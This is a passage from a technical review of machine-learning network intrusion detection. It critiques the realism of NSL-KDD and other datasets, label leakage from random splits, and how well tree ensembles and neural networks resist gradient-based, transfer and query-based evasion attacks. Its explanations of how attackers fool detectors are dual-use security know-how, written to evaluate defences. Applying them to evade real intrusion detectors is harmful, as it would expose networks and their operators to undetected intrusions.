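### Where the traffic came from

A false-alarm rate measured on NSL-KDD would carry over to a real network only if the dataset's normal traffic resembled real network traffic. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes both the background traffic and the attacks in the 1998 and 1999 evaluations as realistic. All three worked at Lincoln Laboratory, which produced the data.

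McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that the laboratory had published too little to support such a claim. The laboratory said that its synthetic traffic was similar to traffic at Air Force bases, but gave few of the statistics behind the comparison. As far as McHugh could tell, nobody had checked whether detectors would raise as many false alarms on the synthetic traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic that sets off false alarms, including storms of reset packets and sudden floods from badly written software. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included any of it.

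The simulated network also carried suspiciously little traffic. McHugh calculated average data rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four of the training days, for a site that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second. This may affect NSL-KDD directly, because 19 of its features compare a connection with other recent ones. On a busier network, many more connections could occur within two seconds of a normal one, and a detector trained on the simulated traffic might mistake the normal connection for part of a flooding attack.

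The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The laboratory ran 114 attacks that gained full control of a machine (U2R) and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attacks on real networks. In KDDTrain+, probe records far outnumber U2R records, partly because one scan produces many connections. Neither mix can be used to estimate how often an operator would meet each kind of attack.

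Some faults in the original data did not carry over to NSL-KDD. Tavallaee and colleagues describe an analysis by Mahoney and Chan, who found that certain values of a packet's time-to-live field occurred only in hostile traffic. A detector with access to that field could score well without learning anything about attacks. NSL-KDD's 41 features omit the field. They also omit network addresses, so a detector cannot learn which simulated computers the laboratory attacked most often.

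McHugh argued that the experimenters had to show that the artificial setting didn't change the results, for instance with a pilot study, and he found no evidence that they had run one. He did not claim to have shown that the setting changed them, so his criticism leaves open both the size and the direction of any error. A false-alarm rate from this data could be too low or too high for a particular network.

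### Random splits and hidden shortcuts

More recent data would not remove every problem. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation but was rare in working intrusion detectors. They argued that learning methods are much better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding something new. Errors also matter much more in intrusion detection than in book recommendation, because an analyst has to investigate every false alarm and a missed attack can do serious harm. Traffic varies so much between networks and over time that "normal" is hard to define.

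This argument mainly concerned anomaly detection, but most NSL-KDD detectors are supervised classifiers. The random split still tests them on the easier task of recognising more connections from the attacks in their training data, with all the connections recorded on the same network during the same weeks.

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers applying machine learning to security, published at leading conferences over the previous ten years, for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. One is data snooping, in which a model trains on information it would not have in practice. A random split can cause this by ignoring time, so that the model trains on records from after the ones it has to classify. Arp and colleagues add that researchers who keep using a well-known dataset gradually adapt their methods to its test data, even if no single paper breaks the rules. They recommend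 adding experiments on newer data. The full list in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) also includes neglect of base rates, evaluation only in the laboratory and unsuitable threat models. An FGSM experiment on a random split of KDDTrain+ could have all of these flaws.

Splitting related records between training and test data can greatly inflate test scores. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) measures this effect on power-system attack data, not network flows. With a random split by row, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data, usually from a few positions away in the same file. Holding out whole files instead lowered a LightGBM model's macro F1 by 0.31. Retuning the model on held-out files recovered only 0.009 of that, so poor settings were not the cause.

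*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the same comparison to traffic from connected devices. Its main tests place each packet capture, a continuous recording of traffic, entirely in either the training or the test data. It also uses a conventional random split of about 3.6 million flows to measure how much scores rise when flows from the same recording appear in both sets.

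KDDTrain+ is open to the same objection. It has no exact duplicates, but two connections from the same flood may be identical except that their connection counts differ by one. A random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data. Neither audit covers KDDTrain+, so it is unknown how much of the 99.5% comes from such pairs.

A second kind of leak comes from features that identify the label for reasons unrelated to the attack. Chakravorty and Elsayed screened each DS2OS feature with a simple lookup classifier, which takes every value of the feature and guesses the class most common for that value. If L is the accuracy of those guesses and p is the share of the largest class, the adjusted score is

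L* = (L − p) / (1 − p)

L* is 0 for a feature that predicts the label no better than always guessing the largest class, and 1 for a feature that determines the label completely. In DS2OS, p was 0.972 and the timestamp had an L of 0.9999, which gives an L* of about 0.996. The value is this high because the attacks were recorded in separate blocks of time, so a model could detect them almost perfectly from the timestamp alone.

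With all twelve features, XGBoost had an accuracy of 99.996% and an attack-class F1 of 0.999. Removing the timestamp lowered F1 to 0.90, and removing the remaining address and identifier columns lowered it to just above 0.8. The 0.59 reported earlier comes from a different selection of five features. That selection also leaves out two columns that Chakravorty and Elsayed dropped for their meaning rather than their scores, so a leak does not explain the whole difference between 0.999 and 0.59.

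### What an old benchmark can compare

People who still use NSL-KDD rarely claim that it resembles a current network. *Jev-IDS*, for example, presents it as a benchmark for controlled comparison with earlier work and treats validation on newer data as a separate task. When Tavallaee and colleagues released NSL-KDD, they also conceded that it might not represent real networks but considered it useful for comparing methods. Even McHugh accepted that the DARPA data was the only substantial collection at the time that allowed repeatable comparisons.

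This is a good defence of some comparisons. If two researchers train on KDDTrain+ and test on KDDTest+, a difference between their scores cannot come from different test records. Likewise, when the same detector classifies the same records before and after an FGSM attack, the attack causes any change in its output, however old the traffic is. The comparison does not show whether real traffic could produce the altered records.

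Rankings of models are less reliable. The difference between XGBoost and LightGBM on KDDTest+ is 0.12 percentage points, or about 27 records. On the random split, all the models score so close to 100% that they can hardly be ranked. Rankings can also reverse on other data. In Chakravorty and Elsayed's experiments, k-nearest neighbours had the lowest accuracy of the six models on KDDTest+ and the highest on DS2OS. McHugh quotes an early speech recognition researcher whose results also changed whenever he changed the test collection, and stabilised only once the collection was much larger.

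*BARS* (2026), a paper on choosing features to reduce false alarms, reports its NSL-KDD results only in an appendix. The official test file, KDDTest+, gives one measurement per method and number of features, compared with five on CICIDS2017 and CICDDoS2019. With only one pair of results, the paper's significance test cannot give a p-value below 0.5, however large the difference. One could still compare two methods record by record on KDDTest+, but that would only show which is better on that file.

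### New attacks, rare attacks and evasion

The gap between a benchmark and a real network has at least three parts, and each requires its own test:

| Difference from the benchmark | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The attack is of a new type | Recall on attack types absent from training |
| Attacks are rare | False-alarm rate on realistic normal traffic, and the precision it gives at a stated share of attacks |
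| The intruder tries to evade the detector | Recall on attack records that the intruder has altered |

A clean benchmark score does not show how well a detector handles new attack types, rare attacks, or records designed to fool it. A random split contains no new attack types. KDDTest+ contains some, but its overall score combines them with familiar attacks and normal traffic. Attacks are too common in both test sets to show how the detector performs when they are rare, and nobody designed the records in either set to fool it.

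Good results on one of these tests also don't carry over to the others. A detector might recognise new kinds of flooding attack but still miss an intruder who pads a few byte counts. Adversarial training might help against that intruder and still leave 29,000 false alarms.

The three problems can add up, and accuracy may barely register it. The table below applies different rates to one million flows with 100 attacks. In the last row, an intruder manages to disguise half of the attacks that XGBoost would otherwise have caught:

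| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% recall, 1% false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% | 99.00% |
| XGBoost at its KDDTest+ rates | 68 | 28,997 | 0.23% | 97.10% |
| The same, with half the detections evaded | 34 | 28,997 | 0.12% | 97.09% |

The losses under FGSM and PGD are too large to be explained by misleading clean scores alone. Moving from a random split to KDDTest+ lowers a detector's accuracy by about 20 points and its recall by 30 to 40 points, whereas PGD hid at least 81% of the attacks from the perceptron of Debicha and colleagues. But a lower clean score does limit the loss that FGSM or PGD can cause. FGSM lowered the recall of Merzouk's perceptron by about 50 points, from 75%. Had recall started at 99% and fallen to the same level, the reported loss would have been 74 points, although just as many attacks would have got through.

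## Whether tree ensembles resist gradient-built attacks

Tree ensembles had some of the best clean scores in the tests above. FGSM and PGD cannot run on them directly because a tree has no usable gradient, but published results differ on whether this gives them an advantage over neural networks. A random forest trained on NSL-KDD resisted altered records computed on other models fairly well, while the performance of one trained on ACI-IoT-2023 dropped sharply at the smallest perturbation budget tested. Much of the difference comes from how each study attacked its forest.

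### A tree with two splits

A decision tree might use two features scaled to between 0 and 1: the share of connections with SYN errors, and the number of connections to the same host. The first split labels every record with a SYN error share of 0.5 or less "normal". The second split labels the remaining records "attack" if the connection count is above 0.20, and "normal" otherwise.

| Record | SYN error share | Connection count | Output |
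|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.21 | attack |
| Count lowered by 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.205 | attack |
| Count lowered by 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 | normal |

The slope is zero for both features, except exactly at a threshold, where it is undefined. FGSM therefore returns the original record at any budget. A test with FGSM would show no loss of accuracy, even though lowering one feature by 0.01 lets the attack evade detection.

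An ensemble's score also changes in steps, but it has many more of them. If a forest has 100 trees and each casts one vote, the score can take only 101 values and stays flat between jumps. The attacker has to flip enough votes to change the majority. This can be hard if the trees rely on different features, but changing one feature may flip many votes if the trees split on it at similar values.

### Three ways around the missing gradient

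An attack built on a differentiable substitute, such as logistic regression or a neural network, transfers to a tree ensemble only to the extent that the two models make similar mistakes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, attribute the low success rates of existing black-box attacks to weak transfer between models, such as from neural networks to trees.

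Query-based attacks work on the target itself, and some of them need only its output labels. The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump both start from a record that the target already labels "normal" and move it towards the attack record for as long as the label stays "normal". Suppose the starting record in the two-split example has a SYN error share of 0 and a count of 0.05:

1. The attack draws a straight line from this record to the original at (1.00, 0.21).
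2. It repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes, and arrives at about (0.94, 0.20).
3. It tries small changes around this point to learn which way the boundary runs.
4. It moves along the boundary to get closer to the original, and repeats the search.

The first pass needs a change of about 0.06 to the SYN error share. Later passes can reduce this towards the true minimum, a change of 0.01 to the count alone.

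The Zeroth-Order Optimization attack (ZOO) is a query method that needs the target's scores as well as its labels. It estimates each slope by making two nearby queries and dividing the difference in score by the distance between them. On the example tree, queries with the count 0.0001 to either side of 0.21 return the same score, so the estimated slope is zero again. Queries 0.02 to either side would straddle the threshold and reveal it. ZOO can therefore fail on a tree for much the same reason as FGSM.

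The third approach uses the structure of the trees. Each leaf covers a box in feature space, so for a single tree the attacker can measure the distance from the record to every "normal" leaf and pick the nearest. Here the two "normal" leaves are 0.5 and 0.01 away. In an ensemble, the attacker must choose one leaf from each tree so that all the boxes overlap, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) expressed this search as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it to completion gives the smallest change that flips the ensemble's classification. They tested the method on handwritten digits and found both boosted trees and random forests very easy to evade.

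Exact search for the smallest adversarial change is slow on large ensembles. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) instead moves step by step between neighbouring combinations of leaves, without guaranteeing that it finds the smallest change. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* replaces each hard threshold with a smooth curve, so gradient methods can work on an approximation of the trees.

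### Nine detectors on NSL-KDD

*Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a thesis by Sharma (2024), and a later journal version of the same work provide the most direct evidence on NSL-KDD. The thesis tested nine kinds of detector: logistic regression, a perceptron, linear and nonlinear support vector machines, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, k-nearest neighbours and label spreading, which passes labels from known records to similar unknown ones.

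The journal version trained all nine detectors on KDDTrain+ and tested them on KDDTest+, with 121 min-max-scaled columns and mostly default settings. Clean F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.81, with the decision tree highest. These baselines are much lower than the 99% of a random split, but the detectors' existing mistakes do not inflate the attack success rates.

PGD ran on a separate logistic regression and a separate perceptron with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, using 1,000 test records. Logistic regression fell to 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.15 and the perceptron at 0.18. For logistic regression, this result has a simple geometric meaning. Ignoring clipping, the smallest budget that brings a record to the boundary is

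ε = |z| / (sum of the absolute weights)

In the worked example in the section on FGSM and PGD, the distance to the boundary was 1.2 / 6 = 0.2. An accuracy of 0% at a budget of 0.15 means that none of the correctly classified records among the 1,000 was more than 0.15 from the boundary. The perceptron's accuracy fell less regularly. It hardly changed between budgets of 0.03 and 0.1, then dropped to zero. Either few of the records it still classified correctly at 0.03 were within 0.1 of a boundary, or PGD failed to find the boundary.

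The transfer tests used larger budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. Attacks using records altered against logistic regression succeeded 100% of the time on four of the nine detectors: logistic regression, the perceptron and both support vector machines. The success rate reached 84% against XGBoost. The random forest and k-nearest neighbours were relatively resistant, and label spreading was more resistant still. Strangely, the success rate against the decision tree fell from 81.8% at a budget of 0.3 to 46.9% at 0.4.

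XGBoost had a clean accuracy of about 80% on KDDTest+ in the tests by Chakravorty and Elsayed. If an attack with an 84% success rate made a detector with that accuracy lose 84% of its correct answers, and its old mistakes remained, accuracy would fall to about 13%.

In Sharma's thesis, the tree models' results are closer together than in the journal version, with transfer attacks succeeding on about 60% to 70% of records against each of the decision tree, the random forest and XGBoost. The success rate against the nonlinear support vector machine also differs, at 77% in the thesis and 100% in the journal version, so the settings or the models probably changed between the two. Whatever the cause, the thesis results are a reason not to read the forest's "relative resistance" as near-immunity.

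Logistic regression was a better substitute than the perceptron for every target except the random forest, even though the perceptron is the more flexible model. In logistic regression, the signs of the gradient depend only on the weights and the label, so every attack record moves in the same direction, toward looking more "normal" overall. That direction reflects broad differences between the classes, and trees often split on the same differences. The perceptron's direction varies from record to record and depends on details of its own boundary that other models don't share.

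The query attacks produced the widest differences:

| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| ZOO | Failed against both support vector machines, the decision tree, the random forest and k-nearest neighbours |
| Boundary and HopSkipJump | Above 86% on eight of the nine detectors |
| Boundary and HopSkipJump on the curved support vector machine | About 53% |

When the attack could aim for a chosen label, every tree model's accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. The altered records stayed within 0.2 of the originals on every feature, except for those used against k-nearest neighbours and label spreading, which required much larger changes. The random forest withstood many transferred records with a budget of 0.3 or 0.4 but failed on changes of 0.2 or less that a search had fitted to it. All of these attacks assume that the intruder can query the detector freely.

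### The forest that fell to 26.8%

Raj and colleagues report a far worse result for a random forest on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset with one benign class and eleven attack types. They compared the forest with two neural networks. One is an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences. They call the other a convolutional network, but it consists of six fully connected layers, so it is closer to a deep perceptron. FGSM and PGD used each network's own gradients, while the forest received records computed on the "convolutional" one. The accuracy and weighted F1, in per cent, were:

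| Attack and budget | "Convolutional" network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 99.98 / 99.98 |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5 / 96.0 | 85.0 / 87.2 | 26.8 / 11.6 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 56.1 / 59.3 | 58.3 / 56.9 | 26.6 / 11.2 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 49.5 / 48.7 | 51.3 / 48.1 | 26.6 / 11.2 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4 / 88.7 | 68.6 / 73.1 | 26.9 / 11.8 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7 / 28.6 | 29.6 / 25.0 | 28.0 / 13.9 |

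Raj and colleagues standardised the features, so their budget of 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation. This is smaller than the 1% of the normalised range they describe.

They call this the "False Champion Problem" because the model with the best score on clean data is the most fragile. They attribute this to the forest's boundaries being abrupt steps, which a small change can cross, while a neural network's boundaries are smooth. That difference doesn't settle the matter, because every classifier changes its label abruptly somewhere. Whether a budget of 0.01 suffices depends on how far the record is from that point, and a record can be very close to a smooth boundary or far from a step.

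Under attack, the forest seems to have labelled almost every record benign. Benign records made up 66,299 of the 246,283 test records, so a detector that called everything benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 of 11.4%, almost exactly the forest's scores under attack. If the forest still flagged a few attacks of each type, all correctly, and passed the rest as benign, its weighted precision would be about 80%, close to the reported values under PGD of 79.0% at a budget of 0.01 and 79.7% at 0.1.

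The forest probably still labelled benign traffic correctly but missed nearly every attack. Raj and colleagues write that benign classification also failed. That is true of its precision, since most records labelled "benign" would be attacks, but it does not seem true of its recall.

The direction of the gradient does not easily explain this pattern. FGSM should push benign records towards the attack classes, just as it pushes attack records towards other classes. It did so on the two networks, where benign traffic was affected more than any other category. The forest, however, apparently labelled records "benign" whichever way the attack had moved them. Although transfer normally weakens an attack, this one also did far more damage to the forest than to the network whose gradients it used, which kept 95.5% accuracy on the same records.

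### Forests on UNSW-NB15

In 2025, Heydari and Nyarko, in *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on UNSW-NB15. They ran PGD with 150 steps and set the budget as a share of each feature's range. Their summary is that the neural network degraded more than the forest, which holds only at the smallest budget:

| Budget | Forest accuracy | Forest AUC | Network accuracy | Network AUC |
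|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 0.99 | 79% | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 70% | 0.77 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 49% | 0.55 | 48% | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 47% | 0.50 | 47% | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 46% | 0.50 | 47% | 0.50 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.01, the forest lost 17 points of accuracy and the network lost 29. At 0.05, the forest lost 38 and the network lost 31, because both fell to nearly the same low accuracy and the forest had started higher. Which model loses more therefore depends mostly on the budget and on each model's accuracy on clean data.

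Heydari and Nyarko do not say which model supplied the gradients used to attack the forest. They trained only these two models, so the network most likely supplied them, which would mean the forest's figures come from a transfer attack. They also do not report F1 or the recall on altered attacks, which would show how much of the loss comes from false alarms.

The attack on the network seems not to have fully succeeded. PGD with the correct labels drove the accuracy of both its direct targets to 0% on NSL-KDD, but here accuracy levels off just below half. The AUC also stops falling at 0.50, although a fully successful attack in both directions would reverse the order of the scores and bring the AUC close to zero. Perhaps large budgets moved many records to places where the gradient vanished. The comparison between the two models is therefore weakest at the larger budgets.

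A follow-up from the same university, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), again used UNSW-NB15 but standardised the features. PGD at a nominal budget of 0.15 reduced the forest's accuracy the most in percentage points, from 95.18% on clean data to 49.81%. A transformer, a type of network that learns how strongly each feature should influence the others, fell from 93.02% to 61.98%, and the ordinary network fell from 78.56% to below 47%.

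PGD started from the original record and took ten steps of 0.01, so no feature could move by more than 0.10. The figures for a budget of 0.15 therefore describe a weaker attack than that budget allows, and a PGD run with enough steps might have lowered them.

The paper also reports a transfer attack in which the forest lost only a little accuracy. This attack was mild because it halved the perturbation budget and because its substitute model was trained on the outputs of a different detector, an adversarially trained network, so the substitute had no particular reason to resemble the forest. The paper describes this attack as FGSM in one place and PGD in another. It lists the more damaging PGD test as white-box, although a forest has no gradients, and does not explain how the gradients were obtained.

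### Why the forests behaved so differently

The four experiments obtained gradients for the forest from different models and measured budgets on different scales:

| Experiment | Dataset | Source of the forest's altered records | Unit of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and the journal version | NSL-KDD | Logistic regression or perceptron | Share of range |
| Raj and colleagues | ACI-IoT-2023 | Six-layer network | Standard deviations |
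| Heydari and Nyarko | UNSW-NB15 | Not stated | Share of range |
| *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, transfer test | UNSW-NB15 | Small network imitating another detector | Standard deviations, halved |

The choice of substitute can change a result considerably. The nine-model study found large differences between logistic regression and a perceptron with everything else held constant. A stronger attack on the substitute does not necessarily transfer better. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), which deals with malware files rather than network traffic, transferred attacks from a neural network to a random forest and found that FGSM's average transfer score was 19.4% higher than PGD's. It attributes this to PGD fitting the substitute's particular curves, while FGSM's cruder direction also works against the forest. Overfitting to the substitute may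 also explain the decision tree's lower success rate at a budget of 0.4, as the journal version of the NSL-KDD study suggests.

But the substitute cannot explain the collapse Raj and colleagues saw at 0.01, because a poor substitute weakens an attack and this attack was far stronger than expected.

Scaling alone doesn't explain the difference either. For a feature with a few extreme values, a hundredth of a standard deviation is much less than 1% of the range. So for most features, the budget that severely degraded the forest on ACI-IoT-2023 was smaller than the one that lowered the UNSW-NB15 forest's score by 17 points.

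The position of the thresholds is a better explanation. Many implementations place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. If a tree on NSL-KDD separates connections that sent 0 bytes from those that sent 281, the threshold is at about 140 bytes, or 0.0000001 after min-max scaling. Every budget in these studies is large enough to move a zero-byte record across it. For a yes/no feature or a one-hot column, the threshold is at 0.5, and a budget of 0.4 cannot move a value of 0 or 1 across it.

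A tree with such thresholds effectively rounds its categorical inputs. It treats a record that is 0.9 tcp and 0.1 udp as ordinary tcp, so the fractional categories that made so many records invalid for neural networks do not affect its output. Any success the transfer attacks had on such a tree came from changes to numerical features, which can still be impossible, for example when a rate no longer agrees with its counts. Some implementations instead place thresholds at observed values. If the threshold were exactly 1, a column lowered to 0.9 would count as 0, and the model would be much more fragile simply because of where the threshold was placed.

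This may also be why the random forest resisted transfer better than XGBoost on NSL-KDD. A forest considers only a random selection of columns at each split (11 of 121 with the usual square-root rule), so some of its trees have to rely on categorical columns that the attack can't flip. XGBoost can split repeatedly on the few numerical features that best separate the training data. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, but a simple test would be to count which thresholds the altered records crossed.

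On ACI-IoT-2023, Raj and colleagues gave their models two suspicious features, the flow's identifier and its timestamp. If attacks occurred in separate blocks of time, a forest could recognise them from the timestamp, as models could on DS2OS. For traffic spread evenly over five days, the standard deviation of the timestamp would be about 35 hours, so a budget of 0.01 would shift it by about 21 minutes. That might be enough to move a short attack out of its block. The identifiers were converted to whole numbers, so a small shift could also turn one flow's identifier into another's. If a forest depended on these columns, its clean score would be misleading, and its collapse under attack would be weak evidence about forests trained on the behaviour of the traffic.

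A data-processing mistake would produce similar results. If the altered records were in different units from the forest's training data, the forest might give almost all of them the same label, whatever the budget. The published figures don't prove that this happened. Running the attack code once with a budget of zero would test for it, since accuracy should stay at 99.98% if the processing is correct.

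### The missing comparison with random noise

Comparing an attack with random changes of the same size is even more important for trees than for neural networks. In a linear detector, the effects of random signs mostly cancel, so with n equally weighted features, FGSM typically shifts the logit √n times as far as noise does, or about 11 times as far with 121 columns.

The two-split tree has no such cancellation. With a budget of 0.02, a random sign lowers the count below its threshold half the time, and the change to the SYN error share makes no difference. An attacker with perfect knowledge would succeed every time, so knowing the right direction only doubles the success rate. A forest lies between these cases, depending on how many of its trees share a nearby threshold.

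Raj and colleagues describe a suitable test in which they add Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but they give no accuracy figures. In their deployment recommendations, they mark the forest as unsuitable under "distribution shift", which covers both the noise and a changed mix of attacks. This hints that the forest may have done badly under noise too. Gaussian noise also doesn't exactly match the attack, since about a third of the changes it makes exceed one standard deviation. Adding or subtracting exactly 0.01 at random would be a cleaner control.

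If the forest fell to 27% again under that control, it would be unusable on any network where measurements vary slightly, and its result would not be evidence about FGSM.

### When a forest survives a transfer attack

A failed transfer attack shows only that one set of altered records did not work. Return to the two-split tree and suppose the substitute is a logistic regression that gives the SYN error share a positive weight and the connection count a negative one. This can happen when two features tend to rise together and the model uses one to correct for the other. FGSM then lowers the SYN error share and raises the count:

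| Attack | SYN error share | Connection count | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.21 | attack |
| Transfer, budget 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.31 | attack |
| Transfer, budget 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.61 | attack |
| Exact search | 1.00 | 0.20 | normal |

The transferred attack fails to fool the tree with a change of 0.4, although a change of 0.01 would have been enough. A larger budget moves the count further in the wrong direction, so until the SYN error share reaches 0.5, repeating the test with larger budgets makes the tree look more robust than it is.

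A success rate that falls as the perturbation budget grows is a warning that the attack is understating the model's vulnerability. On NSL-KDD, at least 81.8% of the records that the decision tree classified correctly were vulnerable at a budget of 0.4 as well as 0.3, assuming both tests used the same records, because the larger budget still allows the smaller changes. The transfer attack failed on many of these records at 0.4 because it overshot the changes that had worked at 0.3.

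For the same reason, a fair test of a forest should count a record as robust only if it survives every attack tried, and at least one of those attacks should work on the forest itself. On a small forest, an exact search can replace these attacks and find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, but none of the network-traffic experiments described here used one. On NSL-KDD, the query attacks defeated nearly all of the forest's correct classifications with changes of at most about 0.2 of a feature's range. This is the best available upper bound on the budget needed, and the true minimum is unknown and could be much lower.

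## Whether an outside attacker can cause the same losses

The query attacks that defeated the NSL-KDD forests needed the detector's output for each trial record, and FGSM and PGD need the weights of the model they run on. An intruder outside the organisation normally has neither. The intruder also has to send packets to change a record, whereas a researcher can edit its values directly. Several groups have tested weaker attackers, mostly on datasets other than NSL-KDD, and their results disagree.

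### What a white-box test grants

A white-box experiment on NSL-KDD gives the attacker several advantages at once:

| The researcher has | An outside intruder has |
|---|---|
| The detector's exact weights | At best a guess at the type of model |
| The feature extractor, the program that turns packets into 41 features | Published feature lists, which the target may not follow |
| The scaling, with each feature's minimum and maximum or mean and standard deviation | Estimates from whatever traffic the intruder can observe |
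| The finished record, open to direct editing | Packets |
| Control of features computed over many connections | Control of the intruder's own connections |
| A detector that stays the same | A detector that the operator may have retrained since |

The scaling is probably the least important of these. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, and scaling divides each feature by a positive number, so the sign is the same in bytes and in scaled units. An intruder without the minimum and maximum would still know whether to send more or fewer bytes, but not how many bytes a budget of 0.1 allows.

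An attacker who lacks the detector's weights can partly make up for this with a substitute model, as the transfer attacks on NSL-KDD showed. Many studies of transfer attacks call the attacker black-box but still provide the target's feature list or extraction software. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) object to this label in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, because an attacker who doesn't know which features the detector uses doesn't know what to change.

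The freedom to edit finished records is much harder to replace.

### From a record to the traffic behind it

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the real objects behind them, such as program files or network traffic. Write φ for the feature extractor and T for the original traffic, so that the record is x = φ(T). FGSM goes straight to x + δ. An intruder needs altered traffic T′, and what comes out of the extractor is

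φ(T′) = x + δ + η

Here η stands for all the other changes that accompany the intended change δ, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. On a linear detector with weights w, the logit changes by w·δ + w·η. If the intended change lowers the logit by 0.6 and the side effects raise it by 0.6, the intruder gains nothing. Side effects don't follow any particular gradient direction, so they can also help the intruder by lowering the logit further.

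Finding traffic T′ that produces a desired record is the inverse feature-mapping problem. It is nearly trivial for digital images, because the features are the pixels, but much harder for NSL-KDD records. If the desired record is invalid, no traffic can produce it.

The problem can be severe for the windowed features. The neptune record in the first section has 144 connections to the same host within two seconds. If all of them belong to the attacker and the flood runs at half the speed, that count falls to about 72 and the same-service count falls from 15 to about 7 or 8. The same-service share stays at about 0.10 and the SYN error share at 1.00. The ten features with a window of 100 connections barely change. FGSM would change all these features by the same scaled amount, but slowing the flood changes two of them a lot and the rest very little.

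The counts in different records also depend on each other. If an ordinary user connects to the flooded server a tenth of a second after one of the neptune connections, the two records' two-second windows overlap by 95%, so their counts cover almost the same connections. An experiment that alters the whole test set may lower the count in the neptune record by 50 and raise the count in the user's record by 50. If the counts started out equal, the altered values would require at least 100 connections in the final tenth of a second, which only the user's window covers. FGSM alters each row separately and does not check whether counts in different rows are consistent.

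Pierazzi and colleagues identify two kinds of search for real attacks. A gradient-driven search uses the model's gradients to choose which changes to make to the object, while a problem-driven search starts with possible changes and tries them out. Against an intrusion detector, both would have to run the feature extractor on the altered traffic to learn what record it produces. None of the FGSM and PGD experiments on NSL-KDD described so far did this.

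### The case that these attacks are impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published since 2022 and organised their requirements into an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the conditions for reaching it. One branch covers edits to the feature vector. It requires access to that vector inside the detection system, knowledge of which features can change, and up-to-date knowledge of the model. The last of these would have to come from an insider or from queries, and detectors of this kind don't report their decisions to outsiders.

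The other branch covers edits to packets. Access is easier here because the intruder already sends the packets. But the altered packets must still work on the network, do harm, and produce the intended features after extraction, even with the side effects of the edits. Failing any one of these conditions stops the attack. The tree has no probabilities, so it shows where an attack can fail but not how often.

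Some researchers assume an attacker who has taken over the detection system and can query it at will. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could find a way to evade detection by trial and error, without using gradients. This is a good objection to the realism of gradient attacks, but the detector fails under either method.

They find three routes with some practical promise, each with a catch:

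| Route | Catch |
|---|---|
| Blind changes, made without any knowledge of the detector | The effect varies between models, and the change may make the traffic easier to detect |
| Side channels, such as response times that hint at what the detector is doing | The signals vary with network load, and the intruder needs access for a long time |
| A substitute trained on data like the target's | The intruder must obtain such data, and the records may not transfer |

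*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes much the same position and treats blind changes as the most practical kind of attack. If blind changes work about as well as FGSM on a given detector, keeping its weights secret does not protect it.

### One day of retraining

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested what happens when the attacker's knowledge is out of date. Their dataset was CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is divided by days. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine, then retrained each one daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The attacker had full access to the model of day n and used its gradients against the models of days n, n+1 and n+2. None of the retraining data contained altered records.

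| Target and attack | Clean accuracy / F1 | Day n accuracy / F1 | Day n recall | Day n+1 accuracy / F1 | Day n+2 accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, FGSM or PGD | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.150 / 0 | 0 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 0.998 |
| Neural network, FGSM | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.756 / 0.677 | 0.513 | 0.938 / 0.934 | 0.966 / 0.966 |
| Neural network, PGD | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.750 / 0.666 | 0.501 | 0.946 / 0.943 | 0.929 / 0.924 |
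| Convolutional network, FGSM | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.842 / 0.863 | 0.995 | 0.957 / 0.959 | 0.989 / 0.989 |
| Convolutional network, PGD | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.584 / 0.689 | 0.920 | 0.930 / 0.933 | 0.971 / 0.971 |

(The text of the paper gives the support vector machine's clean scores as 0.997.)

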